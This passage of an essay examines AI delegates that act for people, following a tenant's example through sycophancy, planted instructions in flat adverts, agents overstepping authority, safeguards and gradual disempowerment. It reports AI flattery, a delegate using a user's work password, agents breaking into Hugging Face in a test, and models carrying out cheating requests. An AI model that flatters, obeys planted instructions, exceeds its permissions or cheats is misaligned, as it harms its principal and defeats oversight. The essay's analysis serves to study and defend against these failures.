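Suppose the tenant can sign a two-year lease at £1,400 a month now, or hold out for £1,350 and risk losing the flat. Holding out would save her £1,200, but losing the flat would cost her £3,000. If there is a 10% chance of losing it, she gains £780 on average by holding out. A tool would probably hold out, but a proxy might sign because the tenant has £5,000 in savings and would hate to move.

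What her delegate should do depends on why she wants to sign. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of losing the flat, it should tell her that the evidence suggests 10%, since holding out loses money on average only if that chance is above about 29%. It can then leave the choice to her. If she understands the odds and still wants to be safe, it has no mistake to correct.

A delegate that copies her caution can still cost her a lot over time. If she keeps her £5,000 in a safe account at 4%, she will have about £11,000 after 20 years, compared with about £34,000 at the 10% return used earlier. Greenblatt's argument holds only if people's delegates invest as well as their rivals do, and a faithful delegate may not do so for a cautious person. Her delegate could show her both figures, along with how much she might lose in a bad year, and let her decide.

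Some people's attitudes to risk don't fit any simple setting. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases the riskier option swaps an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so assigning each prize a fixed value can't explain both preferences.

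Three-quarters of the people in Ellis and Huang's experiment made at least one pair of choices that conflicted in a similar way. The more of these pairs someone made, the less accurately both agents predicted her choices, and accuracy fell more for the agent with written instructions. A delegate would have to decide whether such a person was making a mistake or really valued certainty that much. If its designers don't settle this, it may correct her by default, because AI copies tend to be more rational than people.

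### Flattery in place of advice

A delegate may know what would help its principal but tell her something more pleasant instead. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that matched their views over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

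Suppose the tenant is furious about her boiler and wants to stop paying rent. A flattering delegate praises her for standing up to her landlord and drafts a letter saying she will withhold the rent, though it has read that she could be evicted. She would probably give it a high rating that evening.

Ten of Fell's 12 participants also strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell gave the people and the agents new questions, some agents agreed with their person on every question and others on almost none. People sometimes chose a neutral answer, but the agents never did, and the agents expressed strong opinions more often.

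Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". The descriptions of participants tended to be complimentary, and people often accept vague compliments about themselves as accurate. The participants had also helped build the agents and wanted them to succeed. During the interviews they saw a few answers, which they could keep correcting until they were satisfied, but they never saw the results of the later test.

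Some participants changed their minds after reading what their agent said. One who had opposed automatic control of appliances decided that he objected only to other people controlling them. His thinking may have improved, but a person and her delegate may also come to agree more because the delegate has learned her views or because she has adopted the views it expressed. People's opinions on unfamiliar subjects also change from day to day, so some of the disagreement in Fell's test may not have come from the agents' errors. The study had only 12 participants, so it shows that overtrust can happen but not how common it is.

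### Instructions hidden in what a delegate reads

Hidden instructions like those Gudiño-Rosero tested on AI-run deliberation could also mislead a personal delegate, because a model receives both web pages and its user's orders as text. A landlord could hide an instruction in an advert for any AI agent reading it to recommend the flat and reveal the most its user would pay. The tenant would never see the instruction, but her delegate might follow it even if nobody had changed its model and it had a perfect description of her preferences.

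Bansal and colleagues tried such attacks in their simulated market, where businesses could plant instructions for customers' agents. The attacks made agents based on GPT-4o send all their payments to the cheating business but did not change the choices of agents based on Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are now old, but the difference between them suggests that developers can make agents much harder to trick. However, attackers can also keep trying new wording until something works.

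If the delegate needs the tenant's approval before it sends personal details, an attacker who plants an instruction has to fool her as well as the delegate. The instruction could still make the delegate leave the best flat out of the options it shows her.

### Agents that exceed their authority

A delegate can also break its principal's rules to do what she asked. Suppose the tenant tells her delegate to submit her application by Friday, and the landlord wants a recent payslip. The delegate finds her work password and downloads one from her employer's system. It has served her aim, but she never gave it permission to do this and could lose her job.

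In 2026 some of the most advanced agents went far beyond what their developers allowed. METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

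These cases show that an agent may break a limit it has been given, even when a leading developer is watching. They also strengthen the concern about running many delegates on one model, since the tenant's delegate and her landlord's might share information that the tenant or the landlord wanted kept private.

They are much weaker evidence of how often a consumer's delegate would do such things. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already in a hacking test, and they were working on the same kind of task, not for people with opposing interests. A delegate that renews insurance has fewer reasons to break into anything. OpenAI also never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. But OpenAI's dots run on that model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and can sign in to websites with saved passwords, so a consumer's delegate has some of the access it would need to do harm. A maker that built in a secret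 loyalty would be a further danger.

### Safeguards

In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) proposes that people keep their own profile and give it to whichever AI system they use. The profile would be a document of about 5,000 words describing how its owner reasons, with links to the evidence. The owner could read it, correct it and take it to another company.

Gulaya tested profiles built from the autobiographies of 14 historical figures. One model wrote each profile from half of the book, and another used it to predict what the author did or thought in the other half. AI judges scored the predictions from 1 to 5. For the nine authors the model knew least about, a profile combined with a list of facts raised the average score by 0.89. Their scores had started at 2 or below, so the average was still below 3, the score for a prediction in the right area with the wrong outcome. A deliberately mismatched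 profile produced worse predictions than no profile.

With the right profile and facts, the model almost never refused to answer or hedged, compared with 41% of cases before. That helps when a delegate's predictions are right, but many of these were still wrong. Gulaya develops a product of this kind, and no living user has judged the predictions. A detailed profile would also be very valuable to a landlord who got hold of it.

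Approval thresholds make the delegate ask before it does anything important. In the simplest version it asks if

q × L > c

where q is the chance that its principal would object, L is what the mistake would cost her and c is the cost of interrupting her. If an interruption costs her 20p and there is a 5% chance that she would object, the delegate should buy groceries without asking when a mistake would cost £2, since the expected loss is 10p. It should ask about a lease when a mistake would cost £1,200, since the expected loss is £60.

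This depends on whether the delegate can judge how likely it is to be wrong, and Fell's agents were decisive even when their principals were unsure. Fixed rules would therefore be safer. The tenant could require the delegate to get her approval for any contract longer than a month or any message to her employer. She would also need a limit on total spending, because if only purchases over £100 needed approval, the delegate could make ten purchases of £90 without asking. Software outside the model should enforce these rules, so that a planted instruction can't switch them off.

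Many people would accept the extra work. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a negotiation experiment in which 107 participants said they would prefer an AI adviser next time and 47 preferred a delegate that acted for them, although the delegate produced the best results overall. But approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which AI suggestions influenced the opinions people expressed even though they had the final say. If the delegate shows the tenant one flat with a persuasive summary, she can only approve or reject that flat.

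A readable log would help if it included the options the delegate rejected. The tenant could see that the delegate turned down a quiet flat because the rent was £40 higher, and tell it that she would have paid the extra. Separate software should record all of the delegate's messages and payments, and every page it opens, because the model's own account of its work could be wrong. Few people would read all of this, but an auditor could, and the tenant would have evidence if something went wrong. The log would still not show why the model preferred one flat to another.

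Independent testers could check whether a delegate acts on its person's wishes by inventing users with known preferences. They might create 1,000 imaginary tenants who hate noise and 1,000 who don't mind it, give their delegates the same adverts, and check whether the first group is recommended quieter flats. They could then add a commission for one flat, or plant an instruction in its advert, and see whether that flat moves up the list. The maker should not know which users are imaginary, or it could make its delegates behave better for them.

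### What a delegate would have to pass

Before trusting a delegate with a lease or a pension, a person would need evidence of how well it handles real decisions of that kind. Researchers could ask 1,000 people to record what they would choose before seeing the delegate's choice, then ask them again two weeks later. They would include many cases in which a person differs from others like her, and weight each mistake by how much it would harm her. To pass, the delegate's choices would have to differ from people's answers no more than their two sets of answers differed from each other, both in these cases and in ordinary ones.

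A test should not penalize a delegate for disagreeing with its principal when it has noticed something she missed. When the two disagree, researchers could show her both choices with the same facts, without saying which was hers. If she usually preferred the delegate's choice, that would be evidence that the delegate served her considered interests. An independent expert should prepare the facts, because a flattering or manipulative delegate might otherwise win her over by describing its own choice more favorably.

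The researchers would have to test obedience separately, because a delegate with a good average could still occasionally empty someone's bank account. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students new to delegating, similarly distinguishes errors in an agent's work from actions beyond its authority. If a delegate commits no serious violation in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious violations is below about 3/n. A delegate that takes 20 actions a day, or 7,300 a year, would need a rate below about one in 730,000 to keep the yearly chance of a serious violation under 1%. Establishing that rate would take about 2.2 million trials without a serious violation.

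Automated testing could run that many trials, but the results would apply only to situations that resemble the tests. Attackers look for situations unlike the tests, so testers would also have to pay skilled people to try to trick the delegate, much as ARIA plans to do in its Arena. A delegate with narrower permissions would need fewer trials, because most of its 7,300 actions could not do serious harm.

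No study of AI copies comes close to this. For now, a person can reasonably let a delegate search for flats, draft letters and buy things she can return, but she should still read and sign the lease herself.

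## Whether people who delegate stay in charge or become dependent

Reading the lease takes the tenant an hour, and she wanted a delegate partly to save her such hours. If she checks everything it does, she may spend as long supervising it as she used to spend on the work. Wu and colleagues measure this burden by how often the user has to step in, how long she spends, how hard the decisions are and how much responsibility she carries. Their score is the ratio of this burden to the effort of doing the task without an agent, so a score above 1 means the agent makes more work than it saves.

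They argue that a person with less to supervise has more agency, by which they mean the ability to set and revise her goals, choose what to delegate and adjust when circumstances change. Suppose the tenant wants to move house, get a refund from her energy company and find an evening course. Each project would take her five hours a week, and she has only five hours free, so she can pursue just one. If a delegate cuts her part to an hour each, she can pursue all three and have two hours left, though she sees less of what is done in her name.

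Clients already have this arrangement with lawyers. A person buying a house decides which one to buy and what to pay, though few buyers could do the legal work themselves. A delegate could also help its user keep commitments they have overlooked. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks ago to attend. The agent looks for a later departure and asks the user only if neither commitment can move.

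But a lawyer usually handles one matter for a few months, and a professional body can stop a dishonest one from practising. A delegate might handle someone's rent, savings, medical appointments and messages for decades. Wu and colleagues give no data from users, so they can't show whether people spend the time they save on their own goals or gradually leave those goals to the delegate too.

### Approving without reading

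Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) that people and organisations that keep their AI systems under direct control will lose to competitors that let the systems act alone. He thinks laws requiring human oversight would not help much, because the overseers would approve whatever they saw. They would know that they didn't understand the decisions, that they were the slowest part of the process, and that they could lose their jobs by arguing.

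Suppose a self-employed decorator's delegate sends out 600 quotations a year. She spends five minutes reading each one, which takes 50 hours and costs her £1,200 if her time is worth £24 an hour. The delegate makes a serious mistake in one quotation in 200, and each mistake would cost her £300. Reading therefore saves her about £900 a year, which is less than it costs. If a better model makes one mistake in 1,000, reading saves her only £180. She also loses work while she reads, because some customers take the first reasonable offer, so she would be sensible to stop reading the quotations.

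This calculation leaves out what else she learns from reading. She finds out what jobs now cost and which customers haggle, and she might notice that the delegate has started to recommend a paint supplier that pays the delegate's maker. Once she stops reading, she still owns the business, but she knows less about it each year and could not easily explain its prices.

Programmers have had capable agents for longer than most people. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how they supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently stopped approving each step and started watching for problems, which seems a reasonable way to supervise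 a competent agent. Programmers, however, can check an agent's work by reading the code and running tests, while a tenant may have no quick way to tell that an agent has made a mistake in a lease. The study also doesn't show how many mistakes users missed.

Mowshowitz's argument fits firms better than it fits most of private life. The tenant can take an evening to choose an insurer without being replaced as head of her household. But she does compete with other people for flats, and if twenty applicants have delegates that can accept an offer within seconds, an applicant who insists on reading the lease first will lose the flat.

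### Kings and their ministers

In an interview, Wiblin asked Duvenaud why people wouldn't be richer and more powerful than ever if they owned all the AI. Duvenaud compared these owners to kings, who once owned everything and had absolute power but became figureheads with little room to act and a small share of the wealth. The English aristocracy owned the land and knew the early industrialists, but mostly missed out on the new fortunes. Duvenaud finds it frightening to be the "useless head of state" of a machine-run economy one doesn't understand, though he admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" of how people would lose their income.

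Duvenaud's comparison of humanity to a king with ministers also applies to one person with a delegate. The ministers read the papers, meet the other parties and draft the decisions, and the king signs them. After some years, he knows only what his ministers tell him and could not govern without them. Duvenaud similarly expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He thinks voters might feel better represented at first, since good politicians already rely on advisers.

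The comparison is weaker on why kings lost power. British ministers came to depend on Parliament, which controlled taxes and had its own interests. When William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government in 1834, the new prime minister could not win a majority, and within months the king had to take Melbourne back. A loyal delegate has no such backing, so if the tenant dismisses hers, nobody can force her to reinstate it. A disloyal delegate is more like Melbourne, because its maker may have the money and lawyers to make dismissal difficult.

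The tenant may also find that she can't do without a delegate, even though she can change which one she uses. If landlords, employers and clinics all come to expect an answer within seconds, a person who handles her own affairs will miss out. William IV was in a similar position, because he could choose between ministers more easily than he could govern alone.

Kings also lost their power to other people, and most of their subjects were better off as a result. If the tenant's delegate comes to make her decisions for her, her power may go to the delegate's maker or to nobody.

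### What it takes to dismiss a delegate

A person can dismiss a delegate that serves her badly only if she notices the poor service. The employees in Anthropic's office market mostly didn't notice when they had the weaker model. A tenant has even less evidence, because she can't see the leases her delegate failed to get. A second delegate could review the first one's work once a year, as a company's auditor does. This review would help less if both delegates ran on the same model, since they might share blind spots.

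She also needs an alternative to her current delegate. This could be another delegate, a human adviser or doing the work herself, as long as the people she deals with still accept it.

Finally, she has to be able to take her history to a new delegate, which platforms have reasons to prevent. Suppose her current delegate's mistakes cost her £15 a month. If a new one starts with no information about her, she might spend 20 hours correcting it, worth £240 at £12 an hour. She would need 16 months to recover that, so she may sensibly stay with a delegate she knows is poor. If she can transfer her history and spend only an hour on corrections, she recovers the £12 in less than a month.

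The history should include what the old delegate promised other people, because dismissing it doesn't cancel contracts it has already made for her. Under ordinary agency law, someone who doesn't know that an agent has lost its authority can sometimes still hold the principal to agreements the agent makes afterwards. She therefore has to revoke its passwords and payment rights, and tell her landlord and her bank that it no longer acts for her.

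### Losing a skill and losing control

A person who can't do a task may still be able to dismiss whoever does it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't consider her disempowered, because in their view losing a skill takes away power only if she needed that skill to see her situation accurately, judge what matters to her or act on that judgment.

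Several studies have found that people learn less, or may lose skills, when AI does the work. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practise maths with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, improved even more in practice and did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

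Shen and Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. They also did not finish significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who let it write the code.

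Both experiments tested people who were learning something new. There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

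The tenant doesn't need to know how to draft a lease, but she should know that a clause making her pay for boiler repairs is bad. She learned this from leases she read herself. Someone who rents her first flat at 19 and has always had a delegate may never learn it. The evidence from the Turkish school suggests she would do better with a delegate that asked her what she thought of the clause before giving its own opinion.

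*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that links lost skills to lost power. In Sahoo's account, people are slow, so they delegate more. Their abilities then wither, and resistance becomes less and less possible. This is a theory without data, and not everyone who loses a skill loses the ability to resist. If a few hundred housing experts can still judge a lease, they can test delegates for millions of tenants and publish the results, as consumer organisations do with washing machines. A society has to keep and pay enough of these experts after most people have stopped needing the skill for work.

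### What people hand over to Claude

Sharma and colleagues also measured how often people let an AI system take over their judgment, using 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. On a four-level scale, the ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

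The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with Claude's, or let Claude make choices that depend on their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

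Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked what to say to a partner, sent Claude's words unchanged and came back for the next message. In 0.018% of all conversations, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values because of Claude. Several people who had sent messages Claude wrote said afterwards that "it wasn't me". Claude rarely imposed its views on these people, who usually asked it to decide and seldom disagreed with the answer.

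In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, people gave above-average ratings to the ones that risked disempowering them. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of regretting an action they had taken, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on users to dismiss a bad delegate, because a satisfied user has no reason to look for another one.

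Risky conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The models may have changed, people may have trusted Claude with more personal problems, or different people may have been giving ratings.

These figures are better evidence about advice than about delegates that act. They describe single conversations with one company's product, so they can't show whether a person handed over more each month. Someone who regretted a message may not have told Claude, which would make the figures for actual harm too low. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic at the time and had reason to hope for low figures, while the other two also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and had reason to expect high ones.

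People can also ask for help without losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to a doctor harms a patient only if it leads to false beliefs or choices the patient wouldn't endorse. A tenant who lets her delegate argue with the energy company gives up very little. She gives up more if it writes all her messages to her sister, because it is then taking over part of their relationship.

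### Vague orders and dishonesty

People who delegate may also let a machine do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. In the first two, about 1,400 Americans watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. The table shows how many were honest, depending on who reported the rolls and how people instructed the machine.

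| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote exact rules for a machine | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train a machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Someone who writes a rule has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a two, whereas turning a dial towards profit never requires mentioning a lie. The stakes were only a few cents. Some people may also have thought of the dial as part of a game, though the result was similar when the researchers changed its labels.

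Delegates mostly take orders in ordinary language. When people wrote instructions this way, about 25% asked for some cheating, and they asked human agents to cheat about as often as they asked machines. Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die game and about 60% in a tax evasion game. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may refuse more often. In the die game, all four models behaved mostly honestly only when an explicit ban on misreporting came straight after the user's instructions.

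Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse, and the way they give orders seems to matter a great deal. In a game where people could lose money unless the group contributed enough, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reported that people who delegated acted more cooperatively. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) found that people were about as generous when their partner had chosen to let a language model decide as when the model had taken over at random.

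This is a problem for the argument that people could keep their share of power by copying their rivals' strategies. That argument relies on broad orders like Christiano's, to make money and keep the user in control, which are much more like turning a dial than writing a rule. A delegate with an order that broad could invent a rival offer to get the tenant a lower rent without her ever having to decide whether to lie. The delegate should tell her what it plans to say before it says it, so that if she approves the lie, she at least knows what she is responsible for.

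In the later experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people should always have that option, perhaps as the default. However, the task was short and easy, and people might prefer to delegate an hour-long phone call to an energy company.

### Where wishes come from

In his post, Kulveit briefly mentions a second objection to relying on delegates. He thinks most economic proposals ignore where people's preferences come from. A delegate can serve its principal's wishes perfectly while a culture made largely by AI changes those wishes.

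In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit writes that economists usually treat preferences as fairly stable and leave their origins to others. Some preferences come from biology, but many come from culture, which has its own process of selection. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, a post by a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, gives the example of the crosses people put on Alpine summits, which neither biology nor economics easily explains. The prophecies in its title led many Xhosa people in southern Africa to kill their cattle in 1856 and 1857, and tens of thousands starved. Beliefs this harmful used to die out with their believers. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI could weaken this limit, and the Xhosa post argues that cultural evolution becomes a danger to humanity once it runs on AI.

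Suppose over five years the tenant watches programmes written by AI and gets messages drafted by her friends' delegates. She used to want a home of her own and a say in how her city was run. Now she wants neither, and spends most evenings with an AI companion. A delegate that obeys her instructions, or serves her present wishes, will help her keep living this way. One that serves her considered interests has to ask what she would want after reflection, but she would reflect with ideas from the same AI-influenced culture.

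Parents, churches and advertisers have always shaped what people want, and someone who changes her mind hasn't necessarily lost anything. Anyone who objects that AI delegates shape their users' wishes therefore needs a way to tell good influence from bad. One possible test is whether a person would still accept her new wish if she knew how she came to have it. A tenant might be glad that a documentary put her off buying a house, but not that a company had designed her AI companion to keep her at home.

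A delegate could help her apply this test. It could record what she wanted each January and show her what had changed, along with what she had been reading and watching at the time. It could also tell her that most of the posts she had seen about a new law came from accounts run by a single firm.

But the delegate is one of the influences on the tenant. It chooses which changes to mention, and she may talk to it more than to anyone else. Wu and colleagues expect users and agents to change each other over time, and require the agent's model of its user to stay close to the real person. That condition could be met because the tenant came to resemble the agent, rather than because the agent learned to resemble her. Records from before she had a delegate and friends who disagree with her would help show which had happened.

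*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies to the pessimists that people who lose power gradually have time to understand what is happening and respond, with help from powerful AI. This is a good answer when the loss is visible, as when wages fall. It is less convincing for culture, because people are unlikely to resist a change they have come to want.

### Designs that keep people in charge

A delegate can advise its principal before anything happens and leave every action to her. This arrangement keeps her best informed but takes the most time. She may also keep her skills if the delegate asks for her opinion before giving its own. If it proposes 20 actions a day and each takes her 20 seconds to approve, that adds up to about 40 hours a year, and she will probably soon stop reading the proposals.

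A person can save time by reserving only certain decisions for herself. The delegate handles routine matters, but only she can sign a lease, borrow money or end a friendship. Lawyers similarly leave the client to decide whether to accept a settlement. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that may postpone a project manager's internal launch but can't override the engineers who found a fault. Reserving decisions has the same weaknesses as any approval rule. The delegate can take many small steps that together amount to a reserved decision, or determine which lease she signs by showing her only one flat.

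Periodic review can catch a pattern that no single decision reveals. If the decorator reads 30 random quotations a year, she spends two and a half hours instead of 50 and has a 96% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects one quotation in ten. But she has a 97% chance of missing a fault that affects one in 1,000, so she still needs to approve the most expensive jobs herself. To stay in practice, she could also price a few jobs at the review before looking at the delegate's figures.

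For most people, the best compromise seems to be reserving some decisions for themselves and reviewing random samples of the delegate's work. Insurance could cover some of the failures they miss, though it could not restore the tenant's knowledge of her own affairs. Wu and colleagues suggest policies that pay for specified failures, such as a payment to the wrong person, if the records prove what happened.

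None of these designs removes the pressure to be quick. A law could do that by requiring landlords to hold a flat for 24 hours after offering it to an applicant. Applicants could then read the lease without risking the flat, and landlords would lose at most a day's rent. Businesses that compete across borders would be harder to slow down, because customers would move to competitors in countries without the rule.

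### A study over several years

Researchers could recruit 4,000 adults and randomly assign each to one of four groups: no delegate, a delegate that only advises, one that leaves certain decisions to the person, or one that acts freely. They would follow participants for five years and record their income, free time, skills, opinions and how many of their own goals they reached. Once a year, participants would do a few tasks without AI, such as finding the worst clause in a lease.

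The most useful part of the study would test whether people can still dismiss a delegate. After getting participants' consent and promising to repay any losses, the researchers would make some delegates perform worse at an unannounced time. They would then measure how long people took to notice and whether they switched to another delegate. Half of the participants could take their history to a new delegate, and the other half would have to start again. The researchers would need about 390 people in each group to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who switch.

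If people whose delegates acted freely reached more of their goals than people who supervised theirs more closely, and noticed faults just as quickly, Wu and colleagues would be right that less supervision can mean more agency. If they were happier with their delegates but slower to notice faults, they would be becoming figureheads. The researchers should also show people some of their delegate's decisions from a year earlier and ask whether they still agreed, because ratings given at the time can hide a loss of judgment.

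A trial that gives delegates to some individuals can't measure competitive pressure, because most of their rivals would not have delegates. Researchers would instead have to give delegates to everyone in some towns or trades and to nobody in others. Culture would be even harder to study, because people in every group would watch the same programmes and talk to friends who use AI.
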